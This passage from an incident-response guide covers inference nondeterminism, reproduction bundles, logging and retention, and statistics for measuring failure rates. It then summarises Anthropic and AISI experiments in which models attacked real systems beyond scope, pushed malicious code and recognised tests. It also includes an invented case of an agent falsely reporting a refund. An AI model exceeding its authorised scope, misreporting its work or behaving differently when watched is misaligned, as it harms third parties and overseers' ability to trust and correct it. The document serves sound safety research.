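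The model may also have changed. An application often requests a model by a general name, and the provider chooses which dated version to run. OpenTelemetry therefore has one field for the model requested and another for the model that responded, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as its examples. A team that logs only the requested name can't be sure later that it is testing the same model.

The results from live tools change too. An order lookup may return "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Thursday, so an agent that failed on Monday faces a different situation in a test on Thursday. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also reach the same decision through a different sequence of tool calls, so comparing only the final answers can miss the change.

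Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, with the same version and no tools, answers still vary. The reason is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and drops the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4:

- From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same thing happens with the other two fours, so the total is **1,000**.
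- In pairs, 1,000 + 4 again rounds to 1,000, but 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to **1,010**.

The exact answer is 1,012. Real chips keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller, but a large model does billions of such additions for every word.

The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is, because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch to keep its GPUs occupied. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch has only one request, the GPU has idle units, so it splits the sum between two of them and combines the halves. With four requests, each unit takes whole sums and adds them from left to right. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

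Such a small difference can change which of two possible next words ranks first when their scores are almost equal, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

Routing has a similar effect. A large service sends each request to whichever machine is free, and a different GPU type, software version or number of GPUs sharing the model can change the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues built a system that gives identical answers regardless of the batch, but they exclude these changes from their guarantee.

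### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports the best-known measurement of this effect. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model produced 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

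All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". That difference is harmless, but a pharmacy's AI assistant could split the same way between saying two medicines are safe together and saying they are dangerous.

An AI server can answer the same request differently because the set of requests it receives keeps changing as other users come and go. If it received exactly the same set, it would give the same answers. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware, on the theory that a GPU's units finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

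The company fixed this by rewriting the small GPU programs, called kernels, that add up long lists of numbers, so that they add in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better kernel for one of the operations.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now offer a mode meant to make a model's answers repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as beta, and Zhao and colleagues found that it cut the throughput of large models by up to 74%. Such a mode can also slow requests that don't need repeatable answers. In a test in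 *LLM-42* (2026), one request that did need a repeatable answer cut the speed of a batch of eleven by 56%.

Some methods make output reproducible with less slowdown. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, checks it using a fixed order of addition and redoes any words that could have come out differently. Zhao and colleagues fill every batch to the same size when generating text, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's reproducible mode but wastes most of the computation when few users are active. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% extra delay, but on a single generation of Nvidia chips with fixed software versions, conditions that a company with mixed hardware could not match.

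The modes don't work equally well for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that a model gave to possible next words when the server batched, split or cached the same text differently. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, one configuration of the same mode gave identical scores in only 209 of 784. Different scores don't always lead to different words, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of answers would change. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so a team should check the list before relying on the mode.

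The mode's main limitation for incident response is that it must already have been on when the failure happened. If a team turns it on afterwards, the model will give the same answer every time, and that answer may be a good one. If it had been "Queens, New York", someone looking for the eight odd answers could have repeated the prompt for a week without seeing one. For most products, it makes more sense to run the service at full speed and record what went into each answer.

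### The reproduction bundle

A reproduction bundle is the saved set of inputs, versions, settings and environment details that someone needs to run a failing case again. The last column of the table below shows what a team can still recover if it did not log the field at the time.

| Field | What to save | Reason | If nobody logged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled input | The exact text that the harness sent to the model | The harness may have cut, reordered or added text | Lost, unless every ingredient has a saved version |
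| System prompt | Text and version number | A recent edit may be the cause | In version control, if the team knows which version ran |
| Model | The name requested and the version that answered | One name can cover several versions | Only the provider may know |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other limits on word choice, maximum length, seed | They change how often a rare answer appears | Settings may be in the code; a random seed is lost |
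| Retrieved documents | The text of each passage, in order, with its score | Someone may edit the document or rebuild the index | Lost after the next edit, unless old versions exist |
| Memory | All notes as they stood before the run | The run itself may change them | Lost after the next change |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and argument formats | The model chooses tools by their descriptions | Usually in version control |
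| Tool results | Every call and its raw reply, including errors and delays | The outside world has moved on | Mostly lost; the tool's owner may have logs |
| Filter decisions | Each filter's version, score and action | A filter may have removed a warning or missed a bad answer | Repeatable only with the same filter and text |
| Software versions | Harness, libraries and serving software | An update can change the input or the arithmetic | In the deployment history |
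| Feature flags | The switches that were on for this user | Two customers may be using different versions of the product | Often lost, because users move between groups |
| Timestamps | Start and end of each step, with the time zone | They put events in order and show what date the model had | Mostly lost |
| Hardware route | Region, machine, GPU type and the provider's request number | One faulty or different machine may be responsible | Lost to the customer |
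| Observed and expected behaviour | The raw output, what should have happened, and which rule requires it | Later testers have to know what counts as a failure | The raw output is lost; the team can write down the rest |

The most important thing to preserve is the assembled input, meaning exactly what the model received. A support screen shows the conversation as the customer saw it, but the harness may have sent the model only the last ten messages to save space. In that case, a team that copies the conversation from the screen into a test is testing a different input.

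Tool results need to be stored so that each call gets the right reply when the failure is run again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each reply under the tool's name and a fingerprint of its arguments. That key alone cannot distinguish identical calls that get different replies, as when an agent checks an order twice and finds it shipped the second time. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, avoid this problem by numbering each call, so that the third lookup gets the third recorded reply.

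When several agents work together, the order of their messages is also part of the evidence. The recorder in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) saves each model and tool reply and which steps depended on which, because the replies alone don't show whether one agent had read another's warning before acting.

Some inputs are easy to overlook because no tool call fetches them. Chawla and Koul's recorder would miss the input if a harness read the computer's clock or queried a database directly. *The Log is the Agent* offers a strict mode that exposes such gaps. If a step reads the clock, the replay fails and the system identifies the event responsible. A team can replay an ordinary, successful session this way every month and fix any gaps before it needs the bundle for an incident.

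### A bundle for a failed refund

This invented bundle belongs to the case of the timed-out refund tool, here at an online shop.

| Field | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Assembled input | 6,212 tokens, saved as a file; the harness had dropped the first four messages |
| System prompt | Version 41, which includes "Confirm a refund only after the tool reports success" |
| Model | Requested "shop-large"; "shop-large-2026-09-14" answered |
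| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, maximum 800 tokens, no seed |
| Retrieved documents | Refund policy, revision 12, two passages with full text |
| Memory | One note: "Customer has chased refunds before. Reassure." |
| Tool definitions | Order lookup, version 2; refund, version 3, described as "Sends the customer's money back" |
| Tool results | Lookup: order 58213, €84, returned on November 16. Refund: no reply after 30 seconds |
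| Filter decisions | Input and output both passed; output risk score 0.02, blocking threshold 0.5 |
| Software versions | Harness build 3187, client library 2.8.1 |
| Feature flags | "Short replies" on, as for 10% of customers |
| Timestamps | November 18, 2026, UTC: message 14:02:07, refund call 14:02:11, timeout 14:02:41, answer 14:02:44 |
| Hardware route | Western Europe, provider's request number saved, GPU type unknown |
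| Observed behaviour | The agent said that €84 was on its way; the payment log shows no refund |
| Expected behaviour | Say that the refund has not gone through and pass the case to a person |

If the team had only the customer's chat, it would probably conclude that the model had invented a refund. The bundle gives the team several other possible causes to test, including the note about reassurance, the short-reply setting, the dropped messages and a tool description that doesn't mention failure. Without the seed and GPU type, nobody can repeat this exact run, but the team can still run the case 200 times and count how often the agent makes the false promise.

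### What each grade of bundle allows

| Grade | What the team can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A. Exact re-execution | Make the model produce the same output again, word for word | Every input and setting, the weights, the same type of hardware and software, and a repeatable mode that was on during the failure |
| B. Statistical reproduction | Run the case many times and measure the failure rate | The assembled input, the same model version, the sampling settings and the recorded tool results |
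| C. Reading only | Study what happened | A transcript, when the model version is gone or important inputs are missing |

Grade B is enough for most investigations, because an exact repeat shows only that the system can produce that answer. The team still has to find out whether that happens once in 20 runs or once in 20,000.

Replaying a recording can be mistaken for grade A. The harness runs again, but it takes the model's replies from the log, so the run comes out the same every time. *The Log is the Agent* treats a successful strict replay as proof that a run is reproducible. That is true of the software around the model, but the replay doesn't call the model, so it can't show how often the model would fail again.

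*Proof of Execution* (2026) divides what a run depends on into things software can recalculate, things it can restore from a saved copy, and things no replay can recover because nobody captured them. A single item of the last kind can lower a whole bundle's grade. If the shop had not saved the refund tool's timeout, a new run would call the live tool, which would probably work this time, and the agent's promise would be true.

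Grades can also drop over time. The refund bundle is a B while the provider still offers the September version of the model, and a C afterwards, so the team should run the repeated trials in the first few days, even if it doesn't expect to analyse them until later.

### What customers of a hosted model can't get

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save every field. A customer of a hosted model can't copy the weights, doesn't know which other requests were in its batch, and usually can't tell which type of chip handled its request. Many providers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, but a count of 900 doesn't show whether the reasoning mentioned the timeout.

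The missing reasoning can be important evidence. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the monitor went off largely because of a remark in the reasoning, so a customer with only the tool calls could have missed the incident.

Grade B is therefore normally the best a customer can get, and only with the provider's help. Before signing a contract, it should ask for:

- a dated version name that always refers to the same weights, with the actual version stated in every reply;
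- notice of any change to hidden instructions, filters or serving software under that name;
- several months' warning before a version retires, and continued access for incidents that are still open;
- a hold on deletion, so that the provider keeps its own logs for listed request numbers until the investigation ends.

A provider may not want to keep an old version on public servers, since that ties up expensive GPUs, but it can still keep the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, which costs very little to store. The provider could then load the old version for a day and run the customer's bundle itself.

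Providers also have a commercial reason to hide a model's full reasoning, because competitors can train their models on it. A reasonable compromise is for the provider's staff to read the reasoning and answer specific questions in writing, such as whether it mentions that the refund call failed.

### What standard logs leave out

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a logging tool should not record the system prompt, the user's messages or the model's answers by default, because they are large and often private. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. A team that installs such a tool may not realize that the default log, which contains the model's name, settings, token counts and timings, falls short of even a grade C bundle because it lacks the conversation.

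For live products, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the log. This is right for incident response too, since engineers who watch response times don't need to see customers' medical questions. Many monitoring systems keep only a random share of their logs, so OpenTelemetry says the content should be saved whether or not the system keeps the log entry. If it were saved for only 1% of requests, about 99 out of 100 failures would leave no bundle.

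Some fields take extra work to record even with every option on. For a retrieved document, the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* requires little more than an identifier and a relevance score, so if the document is later edited, nobody can tell which text the model read. The list also has no dedicated fields for filter decisions, the batch or the hardware route. The Coalition for Secure AI's list of essential log fields leaves out temperature, seed and memory, although its forensics advice is to preserve all the parameters used. The OpenTelemetry conventions are still changing, so a team should log which version it uses. According to Wang (2026), they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by August 21.

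The format can hold enough for a rerun if a team turns on the options. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) comes with 10,056 agent sessions in this format, containing 241,674 model calls. Each call includes the full messages, tool definitions and settings, so anyone can resend the exact request.

### Storage and retention

Recording hardly slows an agent down. Chawla and Koul measured a delay of 23 microseconds per recorded step and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. Their six test agents were tiny and used simulated models, so a real product would need far more storage.

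Storing model inputs costs much less than running the model, by a rough estimate. Sessions in the OpenTelemetry release average 24 model calls. If the input grows steadily to 40,000 tokens over a session, at four bytes per token, saving the whole input for every call takes about 1.9 megabytes per session, and saving only what each call added takes 0.16. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would store at most 192 gigabytes daily. Keeping 30 days of this data would cost about $115 a month, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Running the model on the same text would cost $4,800 a day, even at only ten cents per million tokens.

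Copies of an agent's whole working environment are too large to save for every session. If a system ran 100,000 sessions a day, each with a 50-gigabyte disk, saving every disk would take 5 million gigabytes a day. The team should save a copy only when a monitor raises a flag or someone complains, and should do so before resetting the machine.

Thirty days of logs is too short for many AI incidents. Anthropic found its earliest break-in seven months after it happened, and a 30-day log would have lost the evidence about six months before then. In the example above, keeping seven months of full inputs would cost about $800 a month, so cost is a poor reason to delete them early. Customers' privacy is a much better reason, and protecting it may require the team to redact the logs, restrict access or delete them sooner.

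### Showing that nobody changed the record

A regulator, a court or an injured customer may ask how the team knows that its record is genuine. Teams usually use hashes to show this. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different code. If each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, anyone who alters entry 40 also has to recompute every later entry to hide the change.

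Someone with full access to the log could do that, or delete the last ten entries. To prevent this, the team should send the latest hash every hour to somewhere the team can't edit it, such as an outside timestamping service. Even then, the chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the team sent the hash. It doesn't prove that an entry was true when written, or that the software recorded every call.

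An agent that can run commands on a server may be able to edit or delete files there, including its own log, either on purpose or while clearing disk space. A separate service should therefore write the log, using credentials that the agent never receives.

The Coalition for Secure AI also asks responders to keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who has held a copy of the evidence and when. For a bundle, this can be one line for each transfer, with the date, the person and the file's hash. If someone removes a customer's name before passing the bundle on, the hash will change, so the line should give both hashes and the reason for the edit.

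## Reproducing the behaviour

Once a team has a good bundle, it can measure the failure rate, the share of repeated runs of the same case in which the bad behaviour appears. The team needs this number to tell whether a prompt edit helped or the last few runs passed by chance.

### How many runs it takes to see a failure

Suppose that a case fails with probability *p* on every run, and that the runs don't affect each other. As with a random sample of transcripts, the chance that *n* runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the team wants a probability *c* of seeing at least one failure, the chance of a completely clean set has to fall to 1 − *c*:

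(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − c), and so

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to the next whole run.

| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The team doesn't know *p* in advance, so it should start from the lowest failure rate it wants to catch. If that is 5%, it runs the case 59 times. If all 59 runs are clean, the team can be 95% confident that the case as saved fails less than 5% of the time. Before running it thousands more times, the team should check the bundle, because a missing memory note or the wrong model version would also explain why the failure has disappeared.

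Every run also needs a grader, a program, model or person that decides whether the run counts as a failure. For the shop agent that promised a refund it had not made, a short program can compare the promise with the payment log. Free text usually needs a model or a person. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good runs and the true failure rate is also 1%, about half of the flagged runs will be false alarms, so someone should read them all. Anthropic relied heavily on models as graders in its September investigation, and it has more confidence in comparisons between two conditions than in absolute rates. A grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

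### How precise the rate is

Suppose the shop runs its refund case 200 times and the agent makes the false promise in 10 of them. The estimated failure rate is 5%, but another 200 runs could easily give 3% or 7%. The team can express this uncertainty as a range called a 95% confidence interval. If it repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

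The textbook formula, rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), works badly for rare failures. For one failure in 20 runs, it gives a range from −4.6% to 14.6%, and no failure rate can be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this. For *k* failures in *n* runs, its two ends are

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

With one failure in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.9% to 23.6%. With ten in 200 it is 2.7% to 9.0%, and with a hundred in 2,000 it is 4.1% to 6.0%. The estimated rate is 5% each time, and ten times as many runs narrow the interval to only about a third of its width.

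If editing a case cuts its failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the team needs about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the edit cuts the rate from 70% to 20%, fewer than 20 runs of each are enough. Small experiments can therefore find causes with large effects on a frequent failure, but they will miss most causes with small effects.

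### Many samples from one moment

Running one customer's question a thousand times measures precisely how often that question fails, but the team learns almost nothing about the next customer's question. In the pharmacy example, the assistant got one in twenty questions about combining medicines wrong. Every such question may fail 5% of the time, or one question in twenty may fail every time and the rest never. The team can't determine which is true by rerunning a single question.

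Agent transcripts have the same problem. When Anthropic paused a transcript at many different actions and questioned the model, it noted that taking more samples at the same actions would barely improve the precision, because draws from one action are highly correlated. Survey researchers, who face this when they interview several members of one household, estimate how many independent answers their sample is worth:

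effective sample = total draws / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of draws from each point and ρ is the correlation between two draws from the same point. If a team takes 50 draws from each of 20 points and ρ is 0.5, its 1,000 draws are as informative as about 39 independent ones, and more draws from those points could not raise that number above 40. Five draws from each of 40 points would be as informative as about 67 independent draws, with a fifth as many draws in total.

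Points in one transcript also share a history, so even this calculation is optimistic if the team wants to know how the model behaves in general. To learn that, the team needs other transcripts or new scenarios.

### Three ways to run a case again

The method that takes the least work is replay, which means running the recorded case again with the same inputs and versions. The team sends the saved input to the same model, returns the saved result for each tool call, and repeats the run until it can estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Replay works well for a chatbot's answer or a single decision by an agent. It is harder when the agent makes a tool call that isn't in the recording, because there is no saved result to return. The team can end the run there and grade the attempted call, or use another model to generate a result.

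Resampling means restarting the model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit, to see how often it repeats the behaviour. The edit lets a team test a suspected cause. If the team thinks the memory note "Reassure" led to the false refund promise, it deletes only that note, resamples, and compares the results with those from the unedited transcript. Longer continuations take more compute because a second model has to simulate the tools for many turns.

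In a simulated re-creation, the team builds a new environment that imitates the incident's conditions and lets a model act from the start. This method takes the most resources, and the team has to guess which conditions mattered. In AISI's test, for example, a configuration error in some exercises put the network needed for the intended solution off-limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If a re-creation let the model solve the task by permitted means, it would leave out that pressure, and the model might not misbehave.

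| Method | Question it can answer | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | How often does this model fail on this exact input? | Why it fails, or how it handles other inputs |
| Resampling | Does changing this one thing change what the model does next? | Whether the model would have reached this point again |
| Simulated re-creation | Do this model and others get into the same trouble from the start? | How often that happens in real use |

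### Cutting a long case down

A long transcript takes a lot of compute to rerun and contains hundreds of possible causes, so the team should look for the smallest version that still fails. It should first find the point where the outcome was decided. If an agent went wrong somewhere in 1,000 actions, the team can restart it several times from action 500. If it fails nearly every time, the outcome was decided earlier, and the team tries action 250. About ten steps narrow it down to a single action, if the failure rate rises fairly steadily through the run.

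The second step is to shorten the input, using a method called delta debugging. The team cuts half of the input and reruns the case. If the failure still appears, the team keeps the cut. If it doesn't, the team restores that half and tries cutting the other, then repeats the process with smaller and smaller pieces. A deterministic bug needs only one run per cut, but an intermittent failure needs a batch. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the team needs 59 runs per cut if the failure rate is 5%, and nine if it is 30%.

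It therefore helps to raise the failure rate first. In many of the shop's 200 runs, the agent may have asked the customer a question and never reached the refund tool. If the team starts each run from the point just after the tool has timed out, the rate may rise to 30%.

One failure in nine runs shows that the removed piece wasn't essential, but the failure rate could still have dropped from 30% to 10%, so the team should run the final version a few hundred times and compare its failure rate with the original's. Two pieces can also each be enough to cause the failure. If the note about reassurance and the short-reply setting both lead to false promises, removing either one changes little. Adding each piece separately to a case that works will show whether it causes the failure on its own.

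One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that some failures disappear when the run is shortened, because its length is part of the cause.

### Anthropic's resampling experiments

In September 2026, Anthropic used resampling to study three of the incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning, and the main question about that model was whether it would have stopped if it had understood that they were real.

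The transcript has 1,881 actions. Anthropic restarted the model at action 58, when it was only exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to its harmful plan. Anthropic edited the preceding turn or inserted a new one to show the model technical details typical of either a real system or a fake one. The model then continued for five turns while another Claude model simulated the tools, and a model grader judged the restarted model's behaviour.

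At action 67, the model said that the setting might be real in about 11% of runs without evidence that it was real and 88% of runs with it. It took the out-of-bounds action in about 45% of runs either way. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of runs, and the evidence again made no significant difference. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the edit worked.

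Anthropic then added one line to the tool output, stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a copy. After that, the model never continued by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to do the same thing.

In another experiment, a user message reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When this reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. It stopped in 55% of runs when it had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. These figures are all multiples of five, so each may come from only 20 runs. If so, the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% could be due to chance, but the drop from 90% to 40% is too large for that. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model carries on mainly because it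 has already started, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. This is a reason to repeat important limits during long agent tasks rather than state them only at the start.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different cues. It had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested four versions of its transcript:

| What Anthropic inserted | Only read data | Took more intrusive actions | Any action against the target |
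|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice from the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A forceful note from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 runs per version, in which case the first two rows would differ by a single run. Evidence that nobody had authorised the attack changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but evidence that the company was real had no effect because the model already accepted that. A team that tries one kind of cue and sees no effect shouldn't conclude that the model ignores its surroundings.

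The third case shows how a single transcript can mislead. The unreleased research model had stopped when it recognised a real company's name, which looked like good judgement. Anthropic restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, it never stopped. The model might still have stopped in a longer run. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time, and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

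A team can also have newer models continue an old transcript. At the decision point in Mythos 5's transcript, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. But at the decision point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always proceeded, so testing it on only one of these transcripts would have been misleading. The tests covered a single turn, and they made each newer model continue a plan that another model had begun, so they can't show whether it would have begun such a plan itself.

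### The UK institute's replication

In October 2026 AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), its own investigation of the model's attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's project. The investigation used resampling first and then a full re-creation. None of the experiments was connected to the internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack, rather than from its complete transcript. In long tasks, the harness regularly condenses the work so far into such a summary, a step known as compaction, and the model continues from that. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, which stated or implied that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model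 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its tool calls. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

This shortens a case efficiently but also changes it. The original summary had described real people with words such as "persona", and the researchers replaced these with neutral terms in every version, so even the version without clarifications differed slightly from what the model had read in July.

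The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs (12%, with a confidence interval of 4% to 30%).

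Anthropic had stopped Mythos 5's original route with one factual line, but AISI's 16 clarifications had no effect here, possibly because of where they appeared. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, while AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary that also contained the model's own plan. Neither team tested this explanation, and the incidents also differed in other ways.

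Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Responders who ask a model about its conduct should therefore try several wordings before drawing conclusions from its answers.

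For the re-creation, the researchers generated 100 scenarios with Petri, a tool in which one language model plays all the computers and people that another model encounters. Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts. They recorded how far the model went against outsiders, from looking into them to trying to deliver harmful code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
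|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
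| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how reassuring the two zeros are. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go through with it. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since 153 of its 200 runs hit the model's context limit before they were due to end.

The zero for Opus 5.5 is also less precise than it would be with 300 independent runs. If all the runs were independent, the true rate in scenarios of this kind would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But the team ran each scenario three times, and if runs of the same scenario always ended the same way, there would effectively be only 100 results and the bound would be about 3%.

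Anthropic had built a similar re-creation for its September report, with hacking exercises that the model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Both re-creations found a far higher rate for Mythos 5 than for the newer Claude models, but their rates for Mythos 5.1, 33% and 0.3%, differ by a factor of about a hundred. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity. Its simulator also actively tried to elicit bad behaviour. The rate depends so much on how the team builds the re-creation that it makes little sense to quote it as the risk in real use. Comparing models within the same re-creation is safer.

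### Two readings of the same improvement

Anthropic published its own study of the UK incident on October 23, the same day as AISI. Anthropic examined the worst transcript in depth, along with the eight others in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. XenoSpectrum, which compared the two investigations, reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they began. This fits the momentum effect Anthropic described in September.

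Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training, which teaches a model to respect the limits it has been given, may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from its September report. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more tasks that reward the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It then tested this copy and the released Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, meaning arguments that bend the evidence to justify carrying on. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model 4.1. Because both came from the same starting point, this is much stronger evidence for an effect of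 training than a comparison between two separate models. But the test was a simulation, and the extra training could also have made the model better at noticing tests.

AISI's evidence comes from what the models wrote. During the re-creation, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct rather than its skill, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues also read transcripts from the first experiment and think Opus 5.5's good record there may partly come from its greater suspicion that it was in such a test. They therefore cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

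The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. AISI's caution is the safer basis for deciding whether to release a model, because trusting a model that behaves well only in tests would be the more dangerous mistake.

### When the model recognises the test

The main objection to simulated re-creations is that the model may detect that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in the real world.

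This can distort the result in either direction. If a model decides that the people and computers around it are fake, it may do things it would not do to real ones, and the re-creation will exaggerate the danger. In Anthropic's September re-creation, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful action. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to regard the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Some of these conclusions may have been reasonable, because another model wrote the human messages and they could seem fake.

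If a model instead infers that someone is testing whether it behaves well, it may behave better than usual, and the re-creation will hide the danger. A team can't correct for both effects with one fixed adjustment, since a model can reach both conclusions in the same run.

Measuring awareness is also difficult. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test while it worked, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. The model may have suspected a test without saying so, or the question may have given it the idea. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) sensibly treats a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and its tendency to do so as separate things to study.

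The problem seems to be growing. In AISI's re-creation, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their analysis of the incident for this reason. AISI had used the re-creation in September to test Astra before its release, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more attack activity from Astra than from earlier OpenAI models. Some of that increase could come from Astra's belief that nothing it did was real.

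Järviniemi and colleagues reply that evaluators should still treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model says it is in a simulation. Their main reason is that, in the incident, Mythos 5 said its target was simulated while it was attacking a real person, and it often gave reasons that didn't support the claim. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use, where the work was real. A model that does harm whenever it believes its surroundings are fake is therefore dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong.

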